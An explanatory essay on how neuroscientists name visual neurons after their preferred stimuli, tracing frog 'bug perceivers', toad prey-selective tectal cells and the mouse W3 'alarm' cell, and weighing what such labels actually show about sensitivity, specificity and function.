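# From bug detectors to grandmother cells: naming neurons by the stimuli that excite them

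## What it means to name a neuron by its preferred stimulus

Neuroscientists often name a neuron in the visual system after the stimulus that excites it most. Examples since the 1950s include bug detectors in the frog's eye, edge detectors in the cat's brain, face cells in the monkey's temporal lobe and, as a hypothetical extreme, the grandmother cell, which would respond only to one's grandmother. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now name the units inside image and language models the same way. Such a name, or label, records which of the stimuli shown in an experiment drew the strongest response, but readers usually take it to mean much more.

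### From electrode to label

A neuron sends signals along its fibre as brief electrical pulses, or spikes. To record them, an experimenter places a fine electrode next to the cell and counts the spikes while the animal faces a screen. The experimenter first finds the cell's receptive field. *Neural Analysis* (Mollon, 1977), a textbook chapter on feature detectors, defines this as the area of the retina, or of another receptive surface such as the skin, where stimulation can affect the cell's response. Physiologists also use the term for the pattern inside that area, since light in one part may raise the firing rate and light in another may lower it.

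The experimenter then tries stimuli in the receptive field. These are usually artificial stimuli, which are simple, controlled patterns such as spots, bars, gratings of parallel stripes or cardboard shapes. The alternative is natural input, meaning scenes, photographs or films that resemble what the animal sees outside the laboratory. With a grating, for example, the experimenter might turn it in steps of 15 degrees and show each orientation many times. Plotting the average firing rate against the angle gives a tuning curve, which is typically bell-shaped, with a peak at one orientation and a low background rate far from it. The grating at the peak is the cell's preferred stimulus, which means only that it drew the strongest response among those tried. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, describe naming by the peak as the most common way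 to interpret such a curve.

In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, the British physiologist Horace Barlow (1969) used the term "trigger feature" for the pattern whose presence a neuron's firing signals. This is a stronger term than "preferred stimulus" because it interprets what the firing stands for, rather than only describing the results of a set of trials. A neuron that signals one trigger feature and little else is a feature detector.

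The peak of a tuning curve can be a poor guide to which stimuli the cell encodes best. The curve is flat at the top, so a small change in the stimulus there barely alters the firing rate, while the same change on the steep flank alters it a lot. Butts and Goldman calculated, for each stimulus, how much the responses to it reduce uncertainty about which stimulus the animal faced. In a model cell with little noise, meaning little random variation from trial to trial, the best-encoded stimuli lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak. With four times the noise, the best-encoded stimulus was at the peak, because only very high firing rates then stood out from the background. Using measured values, they found that an average cell in the primary visual cortex (V1, the first area of the cortex to process input from the eyes) is noisy enough that naming it by its peak makes sense. For a wind-sensitive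 neuron of the cricket, however, the best-encoded wind directions lay 67 degrees off the peak.

Naming a neuron by the stimulus that excites it most also leaves out whatever makes it fire less. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded from V1 and from V4, an area further along the visual pathway, while monkeys looked at photographs. They trained network models to predict each neuron's responses and found many neurons that fire steadily even when the screen is blank. One kind of visual feature raises such a neuron's firing rate, and a different kind lowers it.

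### Three claims in one label

A researcher who calls a neuron a bug detector claims that bugs excite the cell more than anything else does. The name also implies that the cell is specific, meaning that other things do not excite it, and that the animal's brain uses the cell's firing to find bugs. An experiment can support any one of these claims without settling the other two.

An experiment can identify a neuron's best stimulus only among those tested. Mollon points out that an electrophysiologist cannot know that he has tried every stimulus that would make a cell respond, and that an untried one might do as well or better. He gives the example of a 1971 report by Funkenstein and colleagues that some cells in the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys were specific to one class of the species' calls, or to calls that sounded very similar. Two years later, in a more thorough study, Newman and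 Wollberg found that a given cell usually responded to more than one class of call.

Specificity raises a similar but larger problem, since it concerns the neuron's response to everything that is not a bug. A tuning curve for gratings can show that a neuron is silent to other gratings, but not whether it responds to leaves or shadows. The tested stimuli may also contain a confound. *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a search for neural activity that represents ripeness, using a variety of apple whose red fruit tends to be ripe and whose green fruit does not. Activity that depends only on colour will look like a ripeness signal until the experiment includes apples that stay green when ripe.

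Pohl and colleagues write that before neuroscientists say a response represents something, they try to show that the response is sensitive to that thing, specific to it, invariant, and functional. Invariance means that the response persists when other properties change, so a bug detector should respond to a bug in both sun and shade. Invariance is best treated as part of the claim that bugs drive the cell, because a cell that responded only to brightly lit bugs should have a narrower name.

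A response is functional when later stages of the brain use it, and recording alone rarely proves this. A cell in a frog's brain could fire every time a bug appears, and so every time the frog snaps at one, while other cells guide the tongue. The direct test is to change the firing and see whether behaviour changes. In a 1990 experiment that Pohl and colleagues cite, Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated neurons that shared a preferred direction of motion, and the reported direction of motion shifted towards it. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021) observe in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* that the typical study instead correlates neural activity with controlled variations in stimuli or behaviour, and that scientists commonly take the correlation to reveal a representation.

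### Barlow's argument about near misses

Specificity is the hardest of the three claims for a nervous system to satisfy, and Barlow made it the centre of his 1969 paper. He was responding to Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues, who had sorted the output cells of the frog's retina by the pattern that excited each one. Barlow argued that responding to a pattern is easy. A cell that fires at anything dark will fire at every dark bug. The central puzzle for him was "the ability not to respond accidentally or spuriously to incidental stimuli" that share some features of the pattern. For example, a drifting leaf may be small and dark like a bug, and a shadow may move like one.

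Barlow saw a circular problem here. A system cannot separate a signal from noise without knowing what pattern to look for, but if it fixes its patterns in advance, it will do well only on those. Part of his answer was a wiring scheme that he and William Levick had worked out for the rabbit's retina, where some cells respond to a spot moving one way and hardly at all to the same spot moving back. Excitation passes inward from each point of the retina, while an inhibitory cell carries a delayed signal sideways to the neighbouring point. If the spot moves in the same direction as the inhibitory signal, the inhibition arrives with the excitation and blocks it. If the spot moves the other way, the inhibition arrives too late. Mollon explains that the evidence for inhibition is that a spot moving in the wrong direction can excite the cell less than a stationary spot does, which excitation alone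 could not produce.

Barlow generalised the scheme into a logical rule. A cell at one level fires for

(A or B or C …) and not (X or Y or Z …),

where each letter stands for a class of inputs that fires some cell at the level below. The "or" terms let the cell respond to its pattern in many positions. The "and not" terms remove the near misses. If real detectors work this way, a test with good examples of the pattern exercises only half the mechanism, and the experimenter has to show near misses to find out whether the other half exists.

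Barlow also suggested that the strength of a neuron's firing might express how certain it is that the trigger feature is present, rather than a plain yes or no. For a cell that signals an increase in light, the measure of certainty would be −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the light actually absorbed if no increase had taken place. Cells that he and Levick recorded in the cat's retina behaved somewhat like this, although their firing levelled off at about 100 spikes per second. He left the rest of the decision to other parts of the brain. Someone walking through a dark house towards a swing door needs the evidence from the eyes, but also needs to know how often the door is closed and how bad it would be to walk into it.

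### What a response is worth

The frequency of the closed door has a counterpart in every experiment on a feature detector. Take an invented cell that fires on 90% of film frames that contain a bug and on 2% of frames that do not. Its sensitivity, the rate at which it responds when the named thing is present, is 90%. Its specificity, the rate at which it stays silent when the thing is absent, is 98%. If *b* is the share of frames that contain a bug, the probability that a response comes from a frame with a bug is

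0.90*b* / (0.90*b* + 0.02(1 − *b*)).

In the laboratory, a bug might appear in half the frames because the experimenter wants plenty of responses to study, while outdoors it might appear in one frame in 1,000.

| Per 100,000 frames | Laboratory film | Natural film |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a bug | 50,000 | 100 |
| Responses to those frames | 45,000 | 90 |
| Frames without a bug | 50,000 | 99,900 |
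| Responses to those frames | 1,000 | 1,998 |
| Share of responses that come from a bug | 98% | 4% |

The cell behaves identically in both films, but it looks like an excellent bug detector in the laboratory and outdoors gives about 22 false alarms for every bug it detects. For half of its outdoor responses to come from bugs, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, the experimenter would need to see no false alarms in about 3,300 unrelated bug-free frames.

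The 4% is a problem for the label more than for the cell. A response still multiplies the odds of a bug by 45 in either film. If a second cell with the same rates fires on the same frame, and its false alarms are independent of the first cell's, the probability of a bug outdoors rises to about 67%. A brain that pooled several such cells could find bugs quite well, though no single cell would be a bug detector in the sense the name suggests.

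Pohl and colleagues define sensitivity and specificity differently, in a way that accounts for how rare the stimulus is. Both measures use the mutual information between stimulus and response, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Dividing it by the total uncertainty about the stimulus gives sensitivity, and dividing it by the total variability of the response gives specificity. By their formula, the invented cell's specificity is about 0.69 in the laboratory film and 0.03 in the natural one, where almost none of the variation in firing has to do with bugs.

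*Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* reports how well a cortical cell's response alone could distinguish images with plenty of the cell's preferred feature from images with almost none. For natural images, accuracy was well above the 50% chance level, which is good evidence that the feature affects the cell. But a 50% chance level treats the two groups as equally likely, so the score does not give the share of false alarms when the feature is rare.

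### Why experimenters used simple stimuli

Despite these problems, experimenters still had good reason to use spots and bars. They cannot show a cell every possible image. *Characterize neuronal responses to natural movies in the mouse superior colliculus* calculates that even a screen of 10 by 10 pixels with 10 shades of grey can show 10^100 different pictures. Experimenters therefore have to choose, and with a bar or a grating they can change one property while keeping the others fixed. In photographs, many properties vary together. *In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) argues that when a cell fires at a photograph, it is hard to know whether it responded to the property under study or to another that tends to accompany it. Rust and Movshon would use natural images to test models developed with simple stimuli, but other physiologists dispute this division of labour.

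Simple stimuli are also easy to repeat exactly, which matters because a cell's spike count varies between presentations of the same stimulus. In many cortical cells the variance of the count is about equal to its mean, so a cell that averages nine spikes per presentation will often give six or twelve. Averaging over 25 presentations reduces the typical error from three spikes to 0.6. At one second per presentation, showing each of 12 orientations 25 times takes five minutes. Testing every combination of those orientations with five bar widths and four speeds takes 100 minutes.

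Modern equipment has eased this limit but not removed it. Karantzas and colleagues showed monkeys 15 images in each 2.1-second trial, and between 7,500 and 15,000 different images in a session. To survey 1.2 million images, they still had to use their models' predictions instead of recordings.

Earlier equipment limited the kinds of stimuli experimenters could use as well as the number. Barlow recalled that, some years before 1959, he had tested whether frog retinal cells preferred one direction of movement and had sometimes got "funny" results that suggested they did. But the preferred direction was usually not the one his hypothesis required, and his apparatus could hardly produce smooth movement in different directions, so he dropped the matter. He was not fully convinced that retinal cells can be selective for direction until he and Richard Hill observed it in the rabbit, in work published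 in 1963.

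## The frog's "bug perceivers"

Research on the frog's bug detector began with experiments using spots of light. In 1938 the American physiologist H. Keffer Hartline described a way to record from single fibres of the optic nerve in frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates. He cut open an eye, lifted a thin bundle of fibres from the front of the retina and split it with fine needles until only one active fibre remained. Each fibre comes from a retinal ganglion cell, a neuron that carries the eye's output to the brain. About 20% of the fibres fired for as long as a light shone. About half fired briefly when it came on and again when it went off, and the remaining 30% fired only after it went off. These became the "on", "on-off" and "off" types.

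Hartline also introduced the term "receptive field". In 1940 he mapped the fields of single fibres with a spot of light 0.05 mm wide and found that their size depended on the spot's brightness. One fibre responded to his brightest spot over a patch roughly 1 mm across. A spot one hundredth as bright excited it only within a much smaller patch, and a spot one thousandth as bright did not excite it at all.

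In *Summation and inhibition in the frog's retina*, Barlow (1953) found that light at the edge of an on-off cell's field counteracts light at the centre, so the cell in effect measures how unevenly the light falls. The on-off cells were also very sensitive to movement. According to Mollon, Barlow noted that ganglion cells responding strongly to small moving objects could serve the frog well as "fly detectors".

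### Paper shapes and magnets

Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) that using spots of light as stimuli had limited what physiologists could discover. A bright spot has an intensity and an edge with a certain size, curvature and contrast, and a cell that fires at the spot may be responding to any of these. The four researchers compared the optic nerve to a man who watches the clouds and reports to a weather station in code. If his code words stand for types of things in the sky, nobody will learn them by flashing lights at him. They therefore planned to show the frog as many kinds of things as they could, including things it would eat, things it would flee from and geometrical figures, both still and moving, and then look for what the effective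 stimuli had in common.

The frog suited this plan because its vision seemed simple. Its eyes do not follow prey, and its retina has no central region of sharper vision. A frog will starve among food that does not move, but it will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a dangled piece of meat.

The team worked with the leopard frog, *Rana pipiens*. They opened a small flap of bone to reach either the optic nerve or the tectum, the main visual centre of the frog's midbrain. They then laid the frog on a cork platform under a moist cloth, which kept it still without drugs. In front of its eye they placed an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches (36 cm) across, with a matte grey inner surface. The experimenter moved small magnetic objects along this surface with a larger magnet on the outside. An object 3 mm wide, about the size of a small fly, covered about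 1 degree of the frog's view.

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues describe the procedure more candidly in their 1961 chapter, *Two Remarks on the Visual System of the Frog*. Their objects were silhouettes cut from white, grey or black paper, and they judged the responses by listening to the spikes. They made recordings only to illustrate their papers, because recording early in the work had led them to standardise their methods too soon. They wanted to know which events produced the greatest and least response, and what they could change about an image without changing the response. This was a good way to explore unknown cells, but it left no trial counts, so readers cannot work out how often a fibre responded to the wrong thing.

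Nearly all the fibres fell into four groups. The field sizes below are in degrees of the frog's view.

| Group | What makes the fibres fire | Receptive field | Hartline's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast detectors | A sharp edge in the field, moving or still | 2–4° | On |
| Net convexity detectors | A dark shape with a curved edge that moves or has just moved | 3–5° | None |
| Moving-edge detectors | An edge of any shape, while it moves | 7–11° | On-off |
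| Net dimming detectors | A fall in the amount of light | About 15° | Off |

The fibres in the first two groups are thin and slow, and they make up about 97% of the optic nerve. A rare fifth kind of fibre fires faster the darker the surroundings are.

The fibres called convexity detectors became famous as bug detectors. They had no counterpart in Hartline's scheme, and in 1961 Lettvin and colleagues explained that nobody had seen them before because a stationary spot of light does not excite them. So Barlow's "fly detectors" were different cells. The movement-sensitive cells he described were on-off cells, which belong among the moving-edge detectors in the 1959 scheme. Physiologists had therefore named two kinds of cell in the same retina after the frog's food within six years.

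There is strong anatomical evidence for the four groups. Each group's fibres end in a separate layer of the tectum, and each layer contains a complete map of the retina. Lettvin and colleagues cut one optic nerve in a few frogs and waited about three months for it to regrow. The fibres returned to their original places on the map and to their original layers, so the frog's nervous system evidently distinguishes the groups, whatever they should be called.

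### What excited the convexity detectors

A convexity detector fired when a dark object 3° wide or less crossed its receptive field. It did not respond to changes in the general lighting or to the straight edge of a large dark object. The experimenters moved a dark square, 8° on each side, through a field about 7° wide, and the detector responded well when a corner entered first but not when a side did. Firing increased with the curvature of the boundary until the object was about half as wide as the field. Smaller objects had less effect as they crossed, but an object of less than 0.05° could still make the detector fire if it entered the field and stopped.

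Jerky movement excited the fibres more than smooth movement did, provided the jerks came more than half a second apart. When a small object entered the field and stopped, the fibre kept firing, and a shift barely visible to the experimenter raised the rate again for a while. A tenth of a second of darkness ended this firing, which did not return until the object moved again. The fibre also did not keep firing if the object had entered along the same path a few seconds earlier.

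The darkness of the object made little difference as long as its edge was sharp. A uniform disc only slightly darker than its background excited the fibres much more than one with a very dark centre that faded gradually into the background. Objects lighter than the background produced almost no response unless they stood out enough to cast a shadow at the edge. A pale moth on a dark leaf should therefore have little effect on these fibres, even though a frog might eat it.

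Several tests used stimuli that closely resembled effective ones. When the experimenters moved a pattern of dots as a whole across the receptive field, with the dots no further apart than half the field's width, the fibre gave little or no response, although a single dot of the right size would have excited it. If one dot moved differently from the rest, the fibre responded as if that dot were alone. Two or three separate spots moving together also had less effect than one larger spot made by merging them.

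Lettvin and colleagues also tested these fibres, the convexity detectors, against a natural background. They waved a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, about seven inches from the eye. The fibres did not respond. They then used a magnet to hold an object 1° wide, about the size of a fly, against the part of the picture in the receptive field. The response was excellent when only the object moved, but there was none when they fixed the object to the picture and moved both together.

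The last condition is the most informative because the fibre did not respond, even though an equally dark, small and convex object crossed the retina. The response therefore depends on movement relative to the surroundings. This helps a frog distinguish an insect walking across a leaf from the whole scene sweeping over the retina when the frog turns.

The photograph showed a natural scene, but all the grass in it moved together. In real grass, the wind moves blades, seed heads and shadows separately, and some of them are small, dark and rounded. When a frog hops forwards, nearby stems also shift across distant ones. These movements are the most likely natural causes of a false alarm, and a flat photograph has none of them. The "bug" was also an object on a magnet, not an insect, and the paper describes only one picture and does not give the number of fibres or sweeps. The test shows that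 the fibre can ignore a rich texture that moves as a whole, but not how often it would fire on a breezy day with no insect in view.

### From "convexity detector" to "bug perceiver"

Lettvin and colleagues said that they named each fibre after the quality "which excites the fiber maximally", and that the fibre measures how much of that quality a stimulus has. They gave two reasons for doing this instead of measuring each response precisely. First, a sequence of moving patterns has too many independent variables to test one by one. Even to isolate the effect of curvature, they would have had to try every arrangement of three spots, moving in many different ways. Second, the brain sends fibres back to the retina, and they suspected that signals in these fibres altered the sensitivity of the ganglion cells in an intact animal.

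The rule produced the name "convexity detector". Lettvin and his colleagues used "bug perceivers" only in the last paragraph of their paper, where they admitted that the name had tempted them. They suggested that the fibre's behaviour was a good description of "a system for detecting an accessible bug". The fibre responds best when a dark object smaller than its receptive field enters the field, stops, and then moves about intermittently. Neither a change of lighting nor a moving background affects the response.

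In the 1961 chapter, the same fibres are called "movement-gated, dark convex boundary detectors". The name is clumsy, but it lists conditions that the experimenters had varied: movement, darkness, the direction of the curve and the presence of an edge. "Bug perceiver" goes further and names one kind of object with those properties, though other objects, such as a falling seed, can have them too.

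Naming the fibre after a single quality also hides the other influences on its firing. The rate depends on the object's curvature and size, whether it moves smoothly or jerkily, and whether it has just taken the same path. A small disc moving smoothly and a larger one moving jerkily could therefore produce the same number of spikes. That number alone would not be enough for a later cell to determine how convex the object was, let alone whether it was a bug.

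Lettvin and colleagues also reported that the boundary between the groups was not perfectly sharp. Some convexity detectors responded well to very slightly curved edges and occasionally kept firing when such an edge stayed in the field. In some of these, darkness did not completely end the response to a small object. Others could not sustain firing indefinitely and behaved more like edge detectors, although they never responded to straight edges. Fibres in both slow groups could also fail to respond to movement in one particular direction. Even so, the team found the division into two groups "very marked".

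Their published traces for the convexity detectors make the group look more uniform than this description does. The traces all come from the second layer of endings in the tectum, where the electrode picks up fibres of one kind together. The team considered this an advantage because the individual differences cancel out, leaving only the common properties. Judging whether any single fibre deserves the name "bug perceiver" also requires the individual differences.

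### Objections to the name

In a paper on direction-selective cells in the rabbit's retina, Barlow, Hill and Levick (1964) agreed closely with the ideas of Lettvin and his co-workers but added that "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units". Improbable Research, a science humour site, later reprinted the remark in *Other-name calling by scientists*. Barlow was perhaps an unexpected critic, as he had proposed "fly detectors" himself eleven years earlier.

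Evidence from other species gave a stronger reason for unease about the name. Mollon notes that physiologists later found cells with similar properties in the retinas of many vertebrates, including primates. The mouse's W3 cell is one example. Many of these animals do not live by catching insects. Their cells may have other uses, and a cell that helps a monkey notice something small and distant could still help a frog feed. But a response to small moving objects is not enough to show that a cell exists to find bugs, so the name depends on the frog's diet as well as on the recordings.

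The first of the label's three claims, that bugs excite the cell more than other things do, is fairly well supported if "bug" means a small, dark, rounded thing that moves in jerks. Lettvin and colleagues tried an unusually wide range of stimuli for their time, and this kind excited the fibres most. But they did not report that a real insect excited the fibres more than a paper disc did.

The claim of specificity is harder to defend. Straight edges, changes of lighting and textures that move as a whole do not excite the fibre, which makes it considerably more selective than any retinal cell described before. But it still gives false alarms for other small things that move independently, many of them because of distance. A ganglion cell responds to the angle that an object covers in the frog's view, so a 3 mm fly at 18 cm and a 5 cm leaf at 3 metres count as equally large, although only the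 fly is "accessible", to use the 1959 paper's word.

A defender of the name could reply that frogs make the same mistakes. If a frog leaps at dangled meat, its bug detector should fire at dangled meat too. This reasonably supports the idea that the fibre contributes to feeding, but it does not justify the literal name, because a signal that matches everything a frog will snap at indicates something to snap at, whether or not it is a bug. The fibres also do not match the frog's behaviour perfectly. They can respond to specks that cover less than 0.05°, or about 0.15 mm on the hemisphere.

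The German physiologist Otto-Joachim Grüsser later examined the ganglion cells of frogs and toads and concluded that no type meets the criterion for a prey-specific detector, although their firing does give the brain information that matters for perception. Maturana had already proposed in 1960 that the brain recognises categories of objects from combinations of ganglion cells, with further processing after the retina. On this view, a convexity detector supplies only some of the evidence for a bug.

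### What happens after the retina

The early experiments provided little evidence about the third claim, that the brain uses these fibres to find bugs. The frogs lay still under a cloth, so the team could not compare the spikes with a leap or a flick of the tongue. The team also recorded from cells deeper in the tectum, the next stage after the fibres, and reported in 1959 that none of them behaved even remotely like the fibres above.

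By 1961 Lettvin and colleagues had examined well over a hundred tectal cells and described two extreme types. "Newness neurons" have receptive fields about 30° wide and respond to a moving object, but hardly at all if it repeats the same path within five to ten seconds. "Sameness neurons" cover almost the whole visual field. When a small dark object appears, such a cell begins to fire at some point on the object's path and then gives a burst at each turn or jerk, wherever the object goes. With two objects in view, some of these cells responded to the movements of one and, for several seconds, not to those of the other. Lettvin and colleagues called their descriptions provisional and perhaps "too naturalistic". If these descriptions are right, the tectum combines the retinal signals with the recent history of the scene, and no fibre from the eye controls the tongue directly.

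Jörg-Peter Ewert, a neurobiologist at the University of Kassel, began with behaviour. He measured what toads try to catch, then looked for cells whose firing followed the same rule. He used a machine to move black cardboard rectangles past the toad at a constant speed. Beginning with a 2.5 mm square, he lengthened one side in steps up to 40 mm and counted how often the toad turned towards the dummy or snapped at it in 30 seconds. Lengthening the bar in its direction of travel, like a crawling worm, drew more responses, within limits, while lengthening it across that direction drew fewer. Ewert came to call the two kinds of bar "worms" and "antiworms", although the same piece of cardboard can serve as either if it is turned through 90 degrees.

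This comparison is a good test of a supposed prey detector because the two stimuli have the same area, darkness and speed. The retinal ganglion cells fail the test because their firing depends mainly on the object's extent across its path, so a tall bar and a square of the same height have similar effects. The toad's behaviour, however, depends on how the object's dimensions along and across its path relate to each other.

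Ewert's results in toads do not transfer directly to the frog's convexity detectors, partly because he defined his classes of retinal cell differently. His class R2 has fields of 4–6°, similar to the 3–5° of the convexity detectors. However, brief darkness erases a convexity detector's lasting response, and in Ewert's table R1 has this property but R2 does not. R1, with fields of 2–3°, is closer in size to the contrast detectors, which resumed firing when the light returned. Lettvin and colleagues had also warned that the operations they found in the frog were not the same even in other amphibians. The toad results do support Grüsser's general point that selectivity for prey does not arise in the eye.

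Cells in the tectum that Ewert named T5.2 have receptive fields 20–30° wide and respond selectively to small objects that are longer in the direction of movement. Inhibition from the pretectum, a region just in front of the tectum, partly explains this selectivity. Some pretectal cells, which Ewert named TH3, respond to large objects and to objects that extend across their path, and they inhibit the tectal cells. A worm-like bar excites T5.2 cells without causing much inhibition, but turning the bar upright increases the inhibition and suppresses the response. This inhibition corresponds to the "and not" terms in Barlow's rule.

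Ewert and his colleagues tested this explanation by damaging the pretectum. In one experiment they recorded from a single T5.2 cell in a freely moving toad. When a bar of 2.5 by 20 mm crossed the cell's receptive field lengthwise, the cell fired a strong burst just before the toad turned towards the bar. When the bar crossed upright, the cell barely fired and the toad did not turn. They then made a small lesion in the pretectum on the same side of the brain. After that, the cell also responded strongly to the upright bar, and the toad turned towards it. In other animals they found the same loss of selectivity using kainic acid, which kills nerve cells but spares the fibres that pass between them, so the effect is unlikely to have come from cutting fibres passing through the pretectum.

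These experiments come much closer to the third claim than anything from 1959. The burst precedes the movement, and one operation changes both the cell's selectivity and the toad's. But the experiments do not isolate the T5.2 cells. The lesion also made another class of tectal cell respond to large objects and textures, and the toads began to snap when their own movements shifted the image on the retina and could no longer judge distance. Any of the affected cells might have contributed to the mistaken turn towards the upright bar. Ewert thinks that groups of cells, not T5.2 alone, classify an object as prey.

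Other researchers doubt that the signals combine in the tectum at all. Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth argued in 1994, based on work on salamanders, that three retinal channels stay separate as far as the medulla, the part of the hindbrain that helps to control movement. One channel would carry information about size and contrast, another about movement, and the third about the general level of light. Ewert replied that the branches of many tectal cells reach several layers of retinal fibres, and that recordings from toads show that the tectal cells projecting to the medulla carry signals about size, contrast and movement together. The two sides disagree about where the brain combines the evidence for prey, but neither proposes that a single kind of retinal fibre identifies bugs by itself.

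### Cardboard worms and moving toads

The label "prey-selective" has some of the same weaknesses as "bug perceiver". It comes from experiments with rectangles, and a worm-like rectangle resembles only some of what a toad or frog eats. Frogs grasp long, worm-like prey with their jaws and strike at small, compact prey with the tongue fully extended, so one rule about elongation cannot describe everything they recognise as food. Toads also use colour and touch to recognise prey. To show that a T5.2 cell is specific to prey outdoors, an experimenter would need to test how it responds to moving twigs, grass and shadows, including some that move lengthwise.

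Ewert's laboratory relaxed one artificial condition by recording from animals that could move. His bibliography, *Original Papers on Toad Vision*, includes two 1974 papers with H.-W. Borchers on retinal ganglion cells in freely moving toads. One of them, according to its title, concerns the inhibition of on-off and off cells when the toad closes its eyes. The title of a 1978 paper by the pair reports that closing the eyes does not produce an off response in on-off cells, and raises the possibility that commands from the brain are responsible. Closing the eye darkens the retina, so a physiologist who had tested these cells only with lamps would expect them to fire. Recordings from moving toads may thus reveal limits to a cell's label that would be missed in still ones.

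Movement also affects how the tectal cells respond. When the experimenters paralysed toads with a drug, both retinal and tectal cells responded to the angle an object covered. In freely moving toads, the retinal cells still responded to the angle, but the tectal cells responded to the object's real size. The toad probably judges distance by how the image shifts when the toad moves, which a paralysed toad cannot do. An experimenter who studied only paralysed toads would therefore underestimate how well the tectum can tell a nearby fly from a distant leaf.

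The toad's condition also affects how strongly its T5.2 cells respond. These cells responded very weakly to visual stimuli during the hunting season in toads that had eaten their fill, and during the mating season even in toads that had not eaten. Experience can also change what a toad treats as prey. After repeatedly eating mealworms from an experimenter's hand, toads began to treat large moving objects, including the hand, as prey. Damage to part of the forebrain restored their original preferences. If the tectal cells' responses follow these changes, as Ewert suspects, then their firing reflects what the toad is ready to catch at least as much as what is in front of it.

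## A small-motion detector in the mouse retina, tested with natural films

Researchers tested the frog's convexity detectors with a photograph of grass, but never with a film of what a frog sees as it moves about. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The most numerous ganglion cell type of the mouse retina*, ran a test of this kind on the W3 cell, a mouse ganglion cell that also responds to small moving objects. They projected natural films onto isolated retinas and recorded the spikes of single cells. The W3 cells responded to almost nothing in the films, not even an approaching owl. Even so, the team proposed that these cells alert the mouse to birds of prey.

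### A cell expected to carry fine detail

Zhang and colleagues used a strain of mice whose W3 cells contain a yellow fluorescent protein, so they could find these cells with a microscope. W3 cells have the smallest receptive fields of any ganglion cell in the mouse and are the most densely packed. The lower part of the retina has up to 440 of them per square millimetre, about 13% of all the ganglion cells there. In cats and monkeys, the most densely packed ganglion cells do little processing and transmit the image point by point. The team expected W3 cells to do the same.

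A cell that transmits pixels should fire at almost any scene. The team tested this with film from a wireless camera on the head of a rat roaming an enclosure. Most other ganglion cells in the mouse retina fired vigorously. The team tested three W3 cells in 25 positions each, and none fired a spike in 250 seconds.

This result rules out the idea that W3 cells transmit pixels. It limits their false-alarm rate only loosely, because 250 seconds of silence is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to one spike every 83 seconds. The camera also pointed at the lower half of the rat's visual field. The eye's optics invert the image, so the lower retina, where W3 cells are densest, faces the sky. The film therefore contained little of what most W3 cells are normally exposed to.

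Most of the movement in the rat film came from the rat. A mouse that freezes near a predator has a much steadier view, so the team also used a film of an owl shot with a stationary camera. They shifted the picture to place a cell's receptive field at 81 positions in the scene. During a 12-second approach by the owl, they counted 74 spikes across all positions, or about one every 13 seconds at each position. The spikes came at the edge of the bird's image, and Zhang and colleagues judged them far too few to signal a predator reliably.

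### How distant movement silences the cell

This results from the W3 cell's connections with bipolar cells, which carry signals from the light receptors towards the ganglion cells and, like ganglion cells, come in On and Off types. W3 cells receive excitation from both types through rectified connections, which pass on a rise in a bipolar cell's activity but not a fall. A brighter point and a darker one next to it therefore both excite the W3 cell instead of cancelling out, and a white bar crossing the receptive field produces one burst of spikes at its front edge and another at its back edge.

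The team tested this with a striped grating that covered only the centre of the receptive field. They swapped the light and dark stripes, which left the total amount of light unchanged, and the cell fired at every swap. It still fired when the stripes were 23 micrometres wide, about the width of the area one bipolar cell covers, but not when they were half as wide. A W3 cell can therefore respond to movement much smaller than its receptive field. The direction makes almost no difference.

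Amacrine cells, which carry signals sideways across the retina, deliver inhibition from the surrounding region. This inhibition is also triggered by any local change, whether lighter or darker. A flashing spot twice as wide as the centre of the receptive field abolished the W3 cell's response but only partly suppressed most other ganglion cells. The W3 cell fired when the central grating moved alone, but not when a second grating in the surround moved at the same time.

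The surround supplies the "and not" terms of Barlow's rule in two ways, which Zhang and colleagues found by measuring the currents in W3 cells. It inhibits the W3 cell directly, and it cuts the excitation from the bipolar cells by about half. W3 cells respond to light about 30 milliseconds later than many other ganglion cells, which gives the inhibition time to arrive and block the response.

When a mouse walks or turns its head, the whole image moves and the inhibition keeps its W3 cells silent. A small moving object can excite them only if the background is still or has no pattern, whereas the frog's convexity detector responds even against a moving background. The owl film had a still background, but the bird was so large that, at its edge, about half of the surround moved with the centre. This was evidently enough to silence the cell.

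### Birds against a blank sky

Zhang and colleagues then looked for a natural event in which something small moves across a plain background, and chose a distant bird in the sky. Rather than film one, they took a dark silhouette that the ethologist Niko Tinbergen had used to make animals flee, and moved it sideways across a blank screen at five wingspans per second. The W3 cells fired a strong burst when the silhouette was about 4° wide, which matches the size of their receptive field centre. They fired less, but still reliably, at twice that width, and not at all when the width roughly doubled again.

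An owl with a 1-metre wingspan covers 4° at a distance of 14 metres. Large birds fly at 5 to 12 wingspans per second, so a mouse that reacted to the burst would have 1.2 to 2.8 seconds to escape. By the time the bird looks large enough to silence the cells, about 0.4 seconds remain. The team suggested that W3 cells "may serve as alarm neurons for overhead predators", based on this timing and on the cells' high density in the part of the retina that faces the sky.

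The paper's abstract bases this suggestion on "a survey of naturalistic stimuli", but the two natural films in the survey left the cells almost silent. The only predator that excited them was a drawing, which the team had designed around what they already knew about the circuit. The experiment shows that W3 cells could respond to a distant bird in a clear sky, but not what they do beneath swaying branches, which might silence them when an owl is present or excite them when there is none.

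Distance can cause false alarms here, as it does in the frog. An insect with a wingspan of 1 cm, flying 14 cm above a mouse, covers the same 4° as the distant owl. Mice may do well to run anyway, since an unnecessary dash for cover is much less harmful than being caught.

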